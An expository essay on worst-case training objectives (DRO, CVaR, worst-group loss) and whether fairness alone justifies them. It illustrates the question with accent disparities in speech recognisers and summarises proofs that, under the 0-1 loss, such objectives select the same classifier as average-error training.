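# Can worst-case training objectives be justified on grounds of fairness without assumptions about the test population?

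## Worst-case training objectives and the two reasons for using them

Most machine-learning models are trained to reduce their average error on the training data. A worst-case training objective instead reduces the error on whichever part of the data the model handles worst. Advocates often justify it on grounds of fairness, since a model can do well on average and still serve some people badly, with speech recognition as the usual example.

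*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine speech recognisers on speakers with different accents. It measured word error rate, which is the number of words a system substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 had a rate of 1.9% on LibriSpeech, a standard benchmark of clean read English, and 11.0% on Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud. The Common Voice rate varied widely by accent, with 3.6% for speakers who gave their accent as Canadian, 7.5% for US accents and 19.0% for Indian accents. Indian-accented recordings made up only 511 of the roughly 16,400, or about 3%. Halving the errors on them would lower the overall rate by about 0.3 percentage points, so a developer who watches only the overall rate has little reason to reduce them.

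The average can even improve while the minority rate gets worse. Between Whisper-small and the much larger Whisper-large-v3, the overall rate on Common Voice fell from 16.6% to 11.0%, and the rate for Indian accents rose from 17.6% to 19.0%. Whisper is a bad case: Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a newer system in the same comparison, had 5.8% for US accents and 7.8% for Indian ones. Still, newer systems do not reliably close the gap. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, compared 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets. The average gap between a standard accent and the worst-served accent ran from 9 to 26 percentage points, depending on the dataset, and it shrank significantly over time on only two of the eight. (They chose the accent with the highest average error in each dataset, so these are the largest gaps and not typical ones.)

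In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) call this pattern representation disparity and attribute it to the training objective. A small group contributes little to the average loss, so improving the model's performance on that group lowers the average only slightly. The gap alone does not prove that the objective is the cause. About half of Whisper-large-v3's errors on Indian-accented speech were words that nobody had spoken, many of them in repetition loops, which suggests that the model's design contributed as well as its training objective.

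### The objectives

In an invented example, a recogniser handles one-word voice commands, so each answer is either right or wrong. The data contain 100 recordings, 80 from speakers with accent A and 20 from speakers with accent B. The recogniser gets 4 of the A recordings and 6 of the B recordings wrong.

The 0-1 loss of an answer $\hat y$, when the truth is $y$, is

$$\ell_{0/1}(\hat y, y) = 1 \text{ if } \hat y \neq y, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

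Its average is the error rate, here 10 out of 100, or 10%.

Average-loss training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training data:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; z_i).$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's adjustable parameters, $z_i$ the $i$-th example with its correct answer, and $\ell$ the developer's chosen loss. Suppose another recogniser makes 1 mistake on A and 8 on B. Its overall error rate is 9%, so ERM with the 0-1 loss selects it, even though its error rate for B speakers is 40% rather than 30%.

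In practice nobody trains a large model on the 0-1 loss directly. It jumps between 0 and 1, and training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly as the parameters change. Developers therefore train on a surrogate loss. The most common one is cross-entropy,

$$\ell_{\text{CE}}(\theta; x, y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer $y$ for input $x$. With two possible answers, a model that gives the correct one a probability of 0.6 has a cross-entropy of 0.51 and a 0-1 loss of 0; at a probability of 0.01 the cross-entropy is 4.6 and the 0-1 loss is 1. Once training is over, the usual test of a classifier goes back to the 0-1 loss. A model can thus improve by the measure used in training and stand still by the measure used to judge it.

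Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) swaps the average for a maximum over several distributions:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta; z)].$$

The set $\mathcal{Q}$ is the uncertainty set. We can imagine an adversary who sees the model and then picks the distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ on which it does worst. The recogniser's error rate is 10% on the actual 80/20 mix of accents and 17.5% on a 50/50 mix, so if $\mathcal{Q}$ contains these two mixes, the adversary picks the second. The worst case therefore depends on which distributions $\mathcal{Q}$ includes.

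A popular choice is an f-divergence ball, the set of all distributions within a fixed distance of the training distribution $P$. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, write it as

$$\mathcal{Q} = \{Q \ll P : D_f(Q \,\|\, P) \le \delta\}, \qquad D_f(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[f\!\left(\tfrac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right],$$

with $f$ a convex function for which $f(1) = 0$. The ratio $dQ/dP$ is the weight the adversary puts on each example. Taking $f(t) = t\log t$ gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and $f(t) = (t-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence. The condition $Q \ll P$ means that the adversary can only reweight what $P$ already contains and can never invent a new kind of example. With the chi-squared divergence and $\delta = 1$, the adversary's best move against the recogniser is to weight each of the 10 wrong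 answers by 4 and each of the 90 right ones by 2/3, which gives an error rate of 40%.

Conventions differ between papers. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2021) multiply the chi-squared divergence by one half, so a reweighting at distance 1 in the paper by Hashimoto and colleagues is at distance 0.5 in theirs. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) writes $\phi$ for $f$ and calls the uncertainty set an ambiguity set.

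The adversary in an f-divergence ball is unrestricted, meaning that it can give each example its own weight, even based on whether the model's prediction was wrong, as long as the total reweighting stays within a limit. A restricted adversary must weight examples by group, by input features or through some simple model.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, also has an unrestricted adversary, but it caps the weight on any single example. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, define CVaR at level $\alpha$ as

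$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \max_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \ell(\theta; z_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i = 1, \;\; 0 \le w_i \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha n}.$$

When $\alpha n$ is a whole number, this is the average loss over the $\alpha n$ examples with the highest losses. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the adversary takes the worst 20 recordings, made up of the 10 wrong ones and any 10 others, so the result is 50%. The B speakers also supply 20 recordings, but their error rate is 30%. The adversary's figure is higher because it can include errors from both accents.

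Worst-group loss, by contrast, works from a list of groups $G$ fixed in advance:

$$\max_{g \in G} \; \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell(\theta; z)],$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples within group $g$. With the two accents as the groups, it is 30%. Training on this quantity goes by the name group DRO. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, start from an uncertainty set that contains every possible mixture of the groups; the worst mixture always puts its whole weight on one group, which is why the formula reduces to a simple maximum. Their method needs a group label on every training example, though the finished model never sees the labels. Hashimoto and colleagues deal with hidden groups, whose membership the learning algorithm does not see at all. They turn to an f-divergence ball because they cannot compute the worst-group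 loss.

Training on worst-group loss also assumes that losses are comparable across groups. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) train multilingual speech recognisers with languages as the groups, and they point out that their surrogate loss tends to grow with the length of a recording. A language with long recordings can therefore appear to be the worst served even when the system transcribes it well.

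### A forecast and a claim of justice

Why would anyone want to do well against such an adversary? The literature contains two answers, often within a page of each other.

One reason to use a worst-case objective is uncertainty about the population the model will be used on. Average-loss training suits a model when that population matches the one its training data came from, but Hu and colleagues observe that it often doesn't, because the training sample was skewed or the world has changed since. A developer who does not know how the population will differ can prepare for a range of possibilities by guarding against the worst of them. On this view, the uncertainty set encodes what Sagawa and colleagues call "possible test distributions".

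The other reason is justice. Some people in the present population get much worse service than others, and they can object to that even if the population never changes. For example, B speakers can object to the recogniser's 30% error rate on their speech today, regardless of who uses it next year. Hashimoto and colleagues treat predictive accuracy as a resource to allocate, and appeal to the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off group most.

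Uncertainty about the test population can justify a worst-case objective even where fairness does not. One dataset in Sagawa and colleagues' paper consists of bird photographs, most of them showing waterbirds against water or landbirds against land. The smallest group is waterbirds on land, with 56 of the 4,795 photographs. A model that has learned to rely on the background will fail on that group, which is a good reason to use a worst-case objective if the model may later be used on many such photographs. The mathematics is the same when the groups are speakers with different accents, but poor performance on one group may then be unfair to those speakers, whereas it is not unfair to the birds.

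The phrase "test distribution" therefore has two meanings. In an argument from forecast it stands for a future population, such as next year's users, half of whom might have accent B. In an argument from justice it stands for a subgroup of today's population, such as the B speakers who are already there. The formulas cannot settle which is meant. Duchi and Namkoong show that the uncertainty set behind CVaR consists of every distribution $Q$ for which

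$$P = \beta\, Q + (1-\beta)\, Q' \quad \text{for some distribution } Q' \text{ and some } \beta \ge \alpha.$$

Read from left to right, this splits the present population $P$ into a part $Q$, with a share of at least $\alpha$, and a remainder $Q'$. It doesn't refer to time. Duchi and Namkoong give two motivations, latent subpopulations in the data and shifts after training, and can justifiably give both because the same objective applies to each. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) credits Williamson and Menon (2019) with the purely fairness-based interpretation, in which CVaR is the worst average loss of any subgroup of a given size.

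Evidence about future users affects the two reasons differently, though. If the company behind the voice commands knows that its users will stay 80% A and 20% B, the forecast gives it no reason to care about the 30% figure beyond its share in the average, but this knowledge doesn't affect the claim of justice. If the company is instead about to launch in a country where everyone has a third accent, C, which appears nowhere in its data, the forecast becomes urgent. An f-divergence ball doesn't help in that case, because reweighting A and B recordings never produces a C recording. Duchi and Namkoong mention uncertainty sets based on the Wasserstein distance, which can include examples unlike any in the data but require considerable computation.

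Some cases fall between the two reasons. *Domain Adaptation meets Individual Fairness. And they get along* (2022) traces many instances of algorithmic bias to training data that under-represent some of the people a system serves. The people harmed are current users, so the complaint is about justice, but the diagnosis depends on a factual claim about how those users differ from the training data. In the model of Hashimoto and colleagues, the injustice causes the population shift. Users who meet many errors tend to leave, the next round of training data then contains fewer of them, and the error rate for their group rises further.

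### The question and the assumptions it turns on

Suppose a model's future users come from the same population as its training data, or nobody is willing to say how the two will differ. Is fairness still a reason to train on a worst-case objective, and would doing so produce a different classifier from average-loss training?

At the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Hashimoto and colleagues presented the fairness case for DRO. The difficulty appeared at the same conference, where Hu and colleagues proved that, under the 0-1 loss, training against an f-divergence adversary yields the classifier with the lowest average error. Three years later, Zhai and colleagues described the replies that restrict the adversary as making "extra assumptions on the testing distribution".

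That description suits the forecast. Applied to the claim of justice, it runs together three kinds of assumption that need different support.

An assumption about how the population will change is a prediction that later data can refute, such as "half of next year's users will have accent B, and each accent will sound as it does now." Someone who argues only from justice doesn't need to make such a prediction.

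An assumption about which groups count is different, because choosing the groups is partly a moral judgement and doesn't require predicting anything. Groups defined by accent are obvious candidates, and perhaps any computationally identifiable group should count too, meaning one that some simple rule could pick out from the available data. The most extreme view is that every subset of the recordings counts, including the 10 that the recogniser happened to get wrong, but it is hard to see what those 10 have in common that would justify a complaint of unfair treatment.

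The remaining assumption, the minimum size of a group, has large effects. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the recogniser's CVaR under the 0-1 loss is 50%. At $\alpha = 0.05$ it is 100%, because the adversary needs only five recordings and has ten errors to choose from. With no minimum, a single misheard command counts as a group with a 100% error rate, so all imperfect recognisers score equally badly. Hashimoto and colleagues' guarantee for hidden groups therefore requires a lower bound on the smallest group's share of the population. That share is a fact about the present, but it cannot be determined from data without group labels, and whether a group below the bound has a weaker claim to protection is a moral question.

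The objectives require different assumptions about the groups they protect. Worst-group loss requires a list of groups but is defined for groups of any size. CVaR requires a group size but no list. An f-divergence ball requires neither, only the function $f$ and the radius $\delta$, and Duchi and Namkoong concede that it is hard to say exactly which subpopulation sizes a given ball protects. A developer who sets $\delta$ on grounds of fairness is choosing how small a protected group may be, possibly without knowing what size they have chosen.

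## Proofs that the worst-case objective picks the same classifier as average error

Under the 0-1 loss, the classifier with the lowest average error also has the lowest worst-case score, or ties for it. A larger $\delta$ or a smaller $\alpha$ can raise every imperfect classifier's worst-case score but doesn't change this result. The result holds because an unrestricted adversary uses only the losses, which are all zeros or ones.

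### Why only the error rate counts

Suppose a classifier gets a share $e$ of the examples wrong. The adversary's weights must average 1, and correctly classified examples add nothing to the weighted loss, so the adversary maximizes that loss by putting as much weight as possible on the misclassified ones.

It gains nothing by weighting some wrong answers more heavily than others. Each has a loss of 1, so only their total weight affects the score, and because $f$ is convex, evening out their weights never increases the divergence. The same goes for the right answers. The adversary's problem therefore comes down to two numbers, a weight $r_1$ for every wrong answer and a weight $r_0$ for every right one:

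$$\max_{r_0,\, r_1 \ge 0} \; e\,r_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad e\,r_1 + (1-e)\,r_0 = 1, \quad e f(r_1) + (1-e) f(r_0) \le \delta.$$

This problem depends on the classifier only through its error rate $e$. Two classifiers with the same error rate therefore get the same score, even if one spreads its errors evenly across groups and the other makes nearly all of them on a single group.

For the chi-squared divergence, $f(t) = (t-1)^2$. Write $r_1 = 1 + u$. The condition on the average then forces $r_0 = 1 - eu/(1-e)$, and the divergence is

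$$e u^2 + (1-e)\left(\frac{eu}{1-e}\right)^2 = \frac{e u^2}{1-e}.$$

Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives $u = \sqrt{\delta(1-e)/e}$. The score $e(1+u)$ is then

$$R_{\chi^2}(e) = e + \sqrt{\delta\, e(1-e)}.$$

The formula holds until $r_0$ reaches 0, at $e = 1/(1+\delta)$. From that point on, the adversary puts all its weight on errors and the score stays at 1.

We still need to show that the score never falls as $e$ rises, since the square root shrinks once $e$ passes one half. The whole curve is strictly concave and equals 1 at both $e = 1/(1+\delta)$ and $e = 1$. Its peak therefore lies between these points, so the curve is still rising when it first reaches 1.

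CVaR is simpler. The adversary gives the maximum weight, here $1/\alpha$, to every wrong answer, or to as many as it can before its weight runs out, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(e) = \min\left(1, \frac{e}{\alpha}\right).$$

This also never falls as $e$ rises.

### Two classifiers

Suppose 100 people in a population of 1,000 belong to a minority. Classifier A misclassifies 64 people in the minority (64%) and 36 in the majority (4%). Classifier B misclassifies 12 people in the minority and 108 in the majority, which is 12% of each group. Almost anyone concerned with fairness would prefer B.

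| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 10% | 12% | A |
| Chi-squared ball, $\delta = 0.5$ | 31% | 35% | A |
| Kullback-Leibler ball, $\delta = 0.5$ | 50% | 53% | A |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 50% | 60% | A |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 100% | 100% | neither |
| Worst-group loss | 64% | 12% | B |

Against A, the chi-squared adversary gives wrong answers a weight of 3.12 and right answers a weight of 0.76, which raises the minority's share of the population from 10% to about 23%. But it gives the same weight of 3.12 to the 36 majority members whom A gets wrong. Against B, whose errors fall on both groups alike, the minority's share stays at 10%. The worst-case objective still picks A, because the comparison depends on the total number of errors, which is 100 for A and 120 for B.

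A more cautious setting can turn A's win into a tie, but it can never make B win. A developer who knew that the minority made up 10% of the population might set $\alpha$ to 0.1, but both classifiers make at least 100 errors, enough to fill the worst 10%, so both score 100%. The chi-squared ball includes a population made up only of the minority once $\delta$ reaches 9, and both classifiers score 100% at that setting too. B would win if it had the lower average error, but then ERM would also pick it.

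### The general results for the 0-1 loss

Hu and colleagues prove this for every f-divergence ball with $\delta > 0$. Write $R(\theta)$ for a classifier's error rate and $R_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$ for its worst-case error rate. Their Theorem 1 compares any two settings of the parameters. If $R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1) < 1$, then

$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1) < R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2) \iff R(\theta_1) < R(\theta_2).$$

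If instead $R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1) = 1$, every classifier with an error rate at least as high as that of $\theta_1$ also has a worst-case rate of 1. The theorem holds for any model, from a linear classifier to a deep network, and for a finite sample as well as the whole population.

The proof for a general $f$ compares the adversary's options against a better and a worse classifier. Against the worse one, it could put the same total weight on errors as it did against the better one. Since there are now more errors to share that weight, each weight lies closer to 1 and the divergence comes out below $\delta$. The adversary can spend what is left of its allowance on a still higher score. (If the worse classifier's ordinary error rate already matches or exceeds the better one's worst-case rate, no such argument is necessary, because reweighting only adds to it.)

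Developers usually train several versions of a model and keep the one that does best on held-out data. The proofs imply that if they rank the versions by worst-case 0-1 loss, they will keep the one with the lowest ordinary error. The exception is when versions tie at a worst-case loss of 1, because the ranking then gives no reason to choose one over another.

Zhai and colleagues prove the counterpart for CVaR. Their Proposition 1 covers any family of deterministic classifiers, which always give the same answer to the same input. The classifier in the family with the lowest average error also minimises CVaR, and if that lowest error is below $\alpha$, the two objectives have exactly the same minimisers. The proof relies on the formula $\min(1, e/\alpha)$ for the CVaR of a classifier with error rate $e$. The printed version uses $e/\alpha$ for every classifier in the family, which is correct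 only for those with an error rate of at most $\alpha$. The result still holds, because the others have a CVaR of 1 and can't be minimisers.

*Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) shows that most of the familiar alternative ways of summarising the losses have the same problem. "Criterion collapse" means that minimising one measure also minimises another. A 0-1 loss is 1 with probability $e$ and 0 otherwise, so $e$ determines its entire distribution. Any criterion that depends only on the distribution of losses is therefore a function of $e$, and if that function is increasing, minimising $e$ also minimises the criterion.

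Quantiles rise in a single step. The $\beta$-quantile of the loss is 0 if $e \le 1 - \beta$ and 1 otherwise, so every classifier that is right at least half the time has the same median loss. The tilted risk gives large losses exponentially more influence, and under the 0-1 loss it becomes

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\log \mathbb{E}\left[\exp(\gamma L)\right] = \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\left(1 + e\,(\exp(\gamma) - 1)\right),$$

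which rises strictly with $e$ for any $\gamma > 0$. Both the tilted risk and CVaR belong to a larger class, the optimised certainty equivalents:

$$\inf_{\eta}\; \left\{\eta + \mathbb{E}[\rho(L - \eta)]\right\}.$$

Holland proves that if $\rho$ never decreases, the classifiers with the lowest error rate also minimise this criterion, and that if $\rho$ strictly increases, no other classifier does. For CVaR, $\rho(u) = \max(0, u)/\alpha$ is flat below zero, which is why other classifiers can also minimise CVaR.

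The same argument covers the Cressie-Read divergences, a family that includes the chi-squared divergence and has the Kullback-Leibler divergence as a limit. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) describes the adversary as choosing the weights in such an objective after observing the losses. This also explains why the objective picks the same classifier as average error, since a list of 0-1 losses that doesn't identify the examples contains no information except the number of ones.

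Minimising variance, unlike minimising the worst-case objective, can favour a classifier with a higher error rate. Under the 0-1 loss, the variance equals $e(1-e)$, where $e$ is the error rate. If variance is used to measure unequal treatment, classifier A (0.090) counts as more equal than B (0.106), but a classifier that is wrong about everybody has a variance of zero and counts as more equal than either. Holland shows that minimising the variance, or an asymmetric version of it called the variantile, leads either to the lowest available error rate or to the highest.

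### When training uses a surrogate loss

These results might seem irrelevant because developers train on surrogate losses such as cross-entropy. A worst-case objective built on cross-entropy is not a function of the error rate, so two classifiers with equal error rates can have quite different worst-case cross-entropies.

Hu and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that, given enough freedom, the resulting answers are nevertheless the same. It concerns classification-calibrated losses. Minimising the average of such a loss over all possible functions produces the Bayes-optimal classifier, which answers each input with the label that most often goes with it. The usual losses, including cross-entropy, are calibrated. The theorem makes four assumptions:

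- The function $f$ is differentiable.
- The loss treats all classes alike, or, with two classes, depends only on the margin, which is the model's score with its sign flipped when the correct answer is the negative class.
- The model can represent every measurable function.
- Training uses the true distribution instead of a finite sample.

Under these assumptions, any solution of the worst-case problem gives the Bayes-optimal answer on every input that has weight under the worst-case distribution, and at least one solution gives it on every input. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence and a bounded loss, all solutions give it on every input, because the adversary never reduces an input's weight to zero.

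The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at some input the solution favours the less common label. That can happen only if the adversary has given that label a higher relative weight. But the favoured label has the lower loss, so the adversary could raise the expected loss by moving a little weight to the more common label, and because $f$ is convex, this would not increase the divergence. This contradicts the assumption that the adversary had already chosen the worst-case weights.

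Suppose 100 recordings reach a recogniser as the same sound. In 80 of them majority speakers said "pen", and in the other 20 minority speakers said "pin". The Bayes-optimal answer is "pen", which fails all 20 minority speakers. By Theorem 2 worst-case training gives the same answer, but it changes the model's confidence. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, study CVaR under strictly proper losses, whose average is lowest only when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. They prove that, under regularity conditions, CVaR moves the best prediction away from the true probabilities whenever some but not all outcomes have losses above CVaR's threshold. In their example the true probabilities are 80% and 20%, and with cross-entropy and a threshold of 0.5 the best prediction becomes about 61% and 39%, so the recogniser would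 still answer "pen". The change helps minority speakers if the system asks for confirmation when it is unsure, but not if it simply acts on the likelier word.

With CVaR, a threshold of 0.5 would correspond to an $\alpha$ of about 0.51 if those recordings were the whole population. At any $\alpha$ of 0.4 or less, the best prediction is exactly 50% for each word, so the answer depends on how the system breaks ties. An arbitrary tie-breaking rule could then cause worst-case training to produce more errors than ERM.

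Holland's Proposition 10 extends the surrogate result to optimised certainty equivalents for two-class problems. It assumes a convex, calibrated loss on the margin, a model that can represent every measurable function, and a $\rho$ that is differentiable and strictly increasing. Under these conditions, any sequence of models that brings the criterion towards its minimum also brings the error rate towards its minimum. The tilted risk satisfies the conditions, but CVaR does not, again because part of its $\rho$ is flat.

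Real models can't represent every function, and real data are finite. Hu and colleagues' Theorem 3 deals with this case for models that output a single number. It says that wherever worst-case training comes to rest, in the sense that the gradient is zero, ordinary average-loss training with a "steeper" loss could come to rest at the same parameters. A loss is steeper than $\ell$ if its slope satisfies

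$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{steep}}}{\partial \hat y} = h(\ell)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat y},$$

where $h$ is non-negative, not constant, and never decreases. The factor $h$ is the adversary's weight. Since the adversary never gives a smaller weight to a larger loss, the weights at the solution can be absorbed into the loss itself. For example, the exponential loss $\exp(-m)$ is steeper than the logistic loss $\log(1+\exp(-m))$, where $m$ is the margin, and the factor between their slopes is $h(\ell) = \exp(\ell)$. The Kullback-Leibler adversary uses weights proportional to $\exp(\ell/\gamma)$, with $\gamma$ depending on $\delta$ and the losses. When $\gamma$ happens to equal 1, worst-case training on the logistic loss comes to rest where average training on the exponential loss could.

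If the original loss is convex and calibrated, the steeper loss is too, provided the adversary gives some weight to examples on the decision boundary. Hu and colleagues conclude that worst-case training still targets the best classifier for the training distribution, while giving more weight to outliers. In their experiments with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, it had a higher average error than ERM on every dataset.

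This is a good deal weaker than Theorem 1. Calibration guarantees a common answer only when the model can represent every function, and a limited model may well choose one classifier under a given calibrated loss and a different one under a steeper loss. Theorem 3 doesn't rule this out, and Holland constructs a case where the choice does differ. Only two classifiers are available. One is right on ordinary points and confidently wrong on an outlying point, and the other reverses all its answers. With the outlier at the distance that Holland plots, and 10% of the population located there, the logistic losses are as follows:

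| | Loss on ordinary points (90%) | Loss on the outlier (10%) | Average loss | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on ordinary points | 0.13 | 4.02 | 0.52 | 10% |
| Right on the outlier | 2.13 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 90% |

Average-loss training picks the first row. An objective based on the largest loss, such as CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$, picks the second, because its largest loss is 2.13 rather than 4.02. So a worst-case objective can lead to a different classifier. But if the people at the outlying point are the minority, the second classifier is right for all of them and wrong for everyone else. One group has an error rate of 100% under either classifier, and the second misclassifies nine times as many people as the first.

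In less extreme cases the change could well favour a badly served group, and the proofs don't rule this out. A worst-case objective trained on cross-entropy might produce something like classifier B where ERM produces A. But Theorem 1 limits how anyone could argue for that result. If the new classifier has a higher error rate than ERM's, its worst-case 0-1 score against an unrestricted adversary is no better than ERM's, so any improvement must be on another measure, such as the error rate of a particular group.

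Holland also identifies criteria that avoid collapse even when the model can represent every function. They keep the loss near a target $\tau$ instead of minimising it. One version penalises the distance between the average loss and $\tau$, as in Flooding, an existing training method that reverses the direction of training when the average loss falls below the target. The other penalises the distance between each example's loss and $\tau$. Holland proves (Proposition 13) that if a perfect classifier exists, and the loss never increases as the margin grows and has no upper limit, there is some $\tau$ for which no perfect classifier minimises either criterion.

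The proof is not much use as a defence of fairness, because it sets $\tau$ so high that a classifier can reach it only by making mistakes. The example-by-example version uses a classifier that misclassifies every example. Holland is interested in trade-offs with other properties, such as the size of the model's parameters. Holland trained networks on four image datasets with five criteria, choosing each criterion's setting by validation accuracy. Test accuracy was essentially the same for all five, and the setting chosen for the tilted risk was $\gamma = 0$, which is plain ERM, in every trial. Holland leaves open whether the target-based methods would help with fairness.

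### Where the proofs stop

This equivalence depends on a loss with two values, an adversary that can weight each example separately, and a deterministic classifier. If any one of these is missing, a worst-case objective can pick a different classifier than average error does.

Regression is the clearest case, because its predictions can be wrong by any amount. Hu and colleagues point out that Theorem 3 also applies to regression but has a different meaning there. The developer trains and tests on the same loss, so a steeper loss can make the model more robust as measured by the test loss, though it also makes the model extremely sensitive to outliers.

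In speech recognition, whether CVaR picks the same model as ERM can depend on what counts as an example. Suppose a steady recogniser gets one word in ten wrong in every recording, while an uneven one transcribes 90% of recordings perfectly and gets eight words in ten wrong in the rest, all of which come from minority speakers. If all recordings have the same length and the only errors are wrong words, the average word error rates are 10% and 8%, so ERM picks the uneven recogniser. If each recording is an example and its word error rate is the loss, CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 10% for the steady recogniser and 80% for the uneven one, so CVaR picks the steady one. If each word is an example, the losses are again zeros and ones, CVaR is 100% for the steady recogniser and 80% for the uneven one, and CVaR picks the uneven one. Scoring by recording changes the choice because all of a speaker's words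 in a recording must then share a weight.

The loss also takes more than two values when errors have unequal costs. Suppose a missed disease costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1. One test gives 100 false alarms per 1,000 patients and never misses a case, for an average cost of 0.10. Another gives no false alarms but misses 9 cases per 1,000 patients, for an average of 0.09. The second test has the lower average, but the first has the lower CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$, 1.0 compared with 1.8. Here the worst-case objective protects people against severe mistakes, but it still takes no account of which group they belong to.

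A developer may also judge a model by a metric other than error rate, such as AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. AUC depends on how the model ranks examples, so two classifiers with the same error rate can differ in AUC, and Theorem 1 doesn't establish whether worst-case training improves it. But if the adversary can weight every pair of examples separately, the worst-case and average objectives again pick the same model, because each pair is either in the right order or the wrong one, leaving aside equal scores.

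If the adversary must weight whole groups, it can't give wrong answers more weight than right ones in the same group. Hu and colleagues' own remedy is a restriction of this kind. The score then depends on each group's error rate, which is why B has the lower worst-group loss in the example above. *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* (2025) uses a different uncertainty set. It contains every distribution for which the averages of certain features are close to estimates from the data, including distributions with examples that the training data lack. The theorems about f-divergence balls don't cover such a set. The method gives an upper bound on the overall error whenever the true distribution belongs to the set, which helps with the forecast but doesn't bound the error of any particular group.

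Randomised classifiers are the remaining exception, which *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (2021) notes alongside the collapse of CVaR. Because a randomised classifier gives each answer with some probability, its expected loss on a single example can be anywhere between 0 and 1, not just 0 or 1. Zhai and colleagues base their training method on this fact, and *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025) likewise minimises the worst-case 0-1 loss over randomised classifiers.

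## A fairness guarantee that assumes only a minimum group size

Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the score from worst-case training is an upper limit on the average loss of every group above a chosen size. A developer can use this limit for groups that nobody has identified, even when worst-case training produces the same classifier as ERM. The proof requires no list of groups and no prediction about future users, which makes it the strongest case for choosing a worst-case objective on grounds of fairness alone.

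### From a minimum size to a bound

They treat the population as a mixture of groups,

$$P = \sum_k \alpha_k P_k,$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the share of group $k$ and $P_k$ is the distribution of its examples. The developer knows neither the number of groups nor their shares or distributions. The aim is to limit the loss $R_k(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{P_k}[\ell(\theta; z)]$ of whichever group does worst.

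Take a group with a share of 10%. Moving from the whole population to that group alone multiplies the weight of any example by at most 10. In general the weight $w = dP_k/dP$ is at most $1/\alpha_k$, because $\alpha_k P_k$ is one part of $P$. The weights also average 1 under $P$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_P[(w-1)^2] = \mathbb{E}_P[w^2] - 1 \le \frac{1}{\alpha_k}\,\mathbb{E}_P[w] - 1 = \frac{1}{\alpha_k} - 1.$$

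The left side is the chi-squared divergence between the group and the population. The group therefore lies inside a chi-squared ball of radius $1/\alpha_k - 1$, and an adversary who can pick any distribution in the ball can pick this group. If no group has a share below $\alpha$, one radius covers them all:

$$R_k(\theta) \le R_{\text{dro}}(\theta; \delta) \quad \text{for every group } k, \text{ with } \delta = \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1.$$

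This holds for any model and any loss.

The paper's Proposition 2 uses a larger radius, $(1/\alpha_k - 1)^2$, because its proof bounds $(w-1)^2$ separately at every example instead of using the average of the weights. For a 10% group, this gives 81 rather than 9. The paper's radius is too small, however, for groups that make up more than half the population. For example, a group with an 80% share and no examples in common with the rest lies at distance 0.25, outside the paper's radius of 0.0625. This does no harm in practice, since the smallest of two or more groups never exceeds half the population.

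A developer has to estimate $R_{\text{dro}}$ from a sample, and the larger radius also makes this harder. For bounded losses and the chi-squared divergence, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the estimation error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, as it does for an average. But the constant in their result grows in proportion to $1+\delta$, so at $\alpha = 0.1$ the paper's radius makes it about eight times as large.

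CVaR offers the same protection with a tighter bound. *Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao et al., 2024) proves that the worst-group loss is at most CVaR, the average of the highest $\alpha$ share of losses, and that CVaR is at most the chi-squared score. CVaR is the worst-case loss over all reweightings with weights up to $1/\alpha$, and the calculation above shows that these all lie inside the chi-squared ball.

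Li and colleagues also describe a way to estimate a group's share without recording who belongs to it. Each person flips a coin in private and, if it lands tails, truthfully answers whether they belong to the group. If it lands heads, a second flip decides the answer. When a share $\beta$ of people answer "yes", the group's estimated share is $2\beta - 1/2$, so 30% of "yes" answers gives an estimate of 10%. With 1,000 respondents the standard error is about 3 percentage points, and a cautious developer would set $\alpha$ well below the estimate. The method only works for groups that someone has thought to ask about, so developers still have to choose the minimum size for hidden groups.

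### What the bound is worth for error rates

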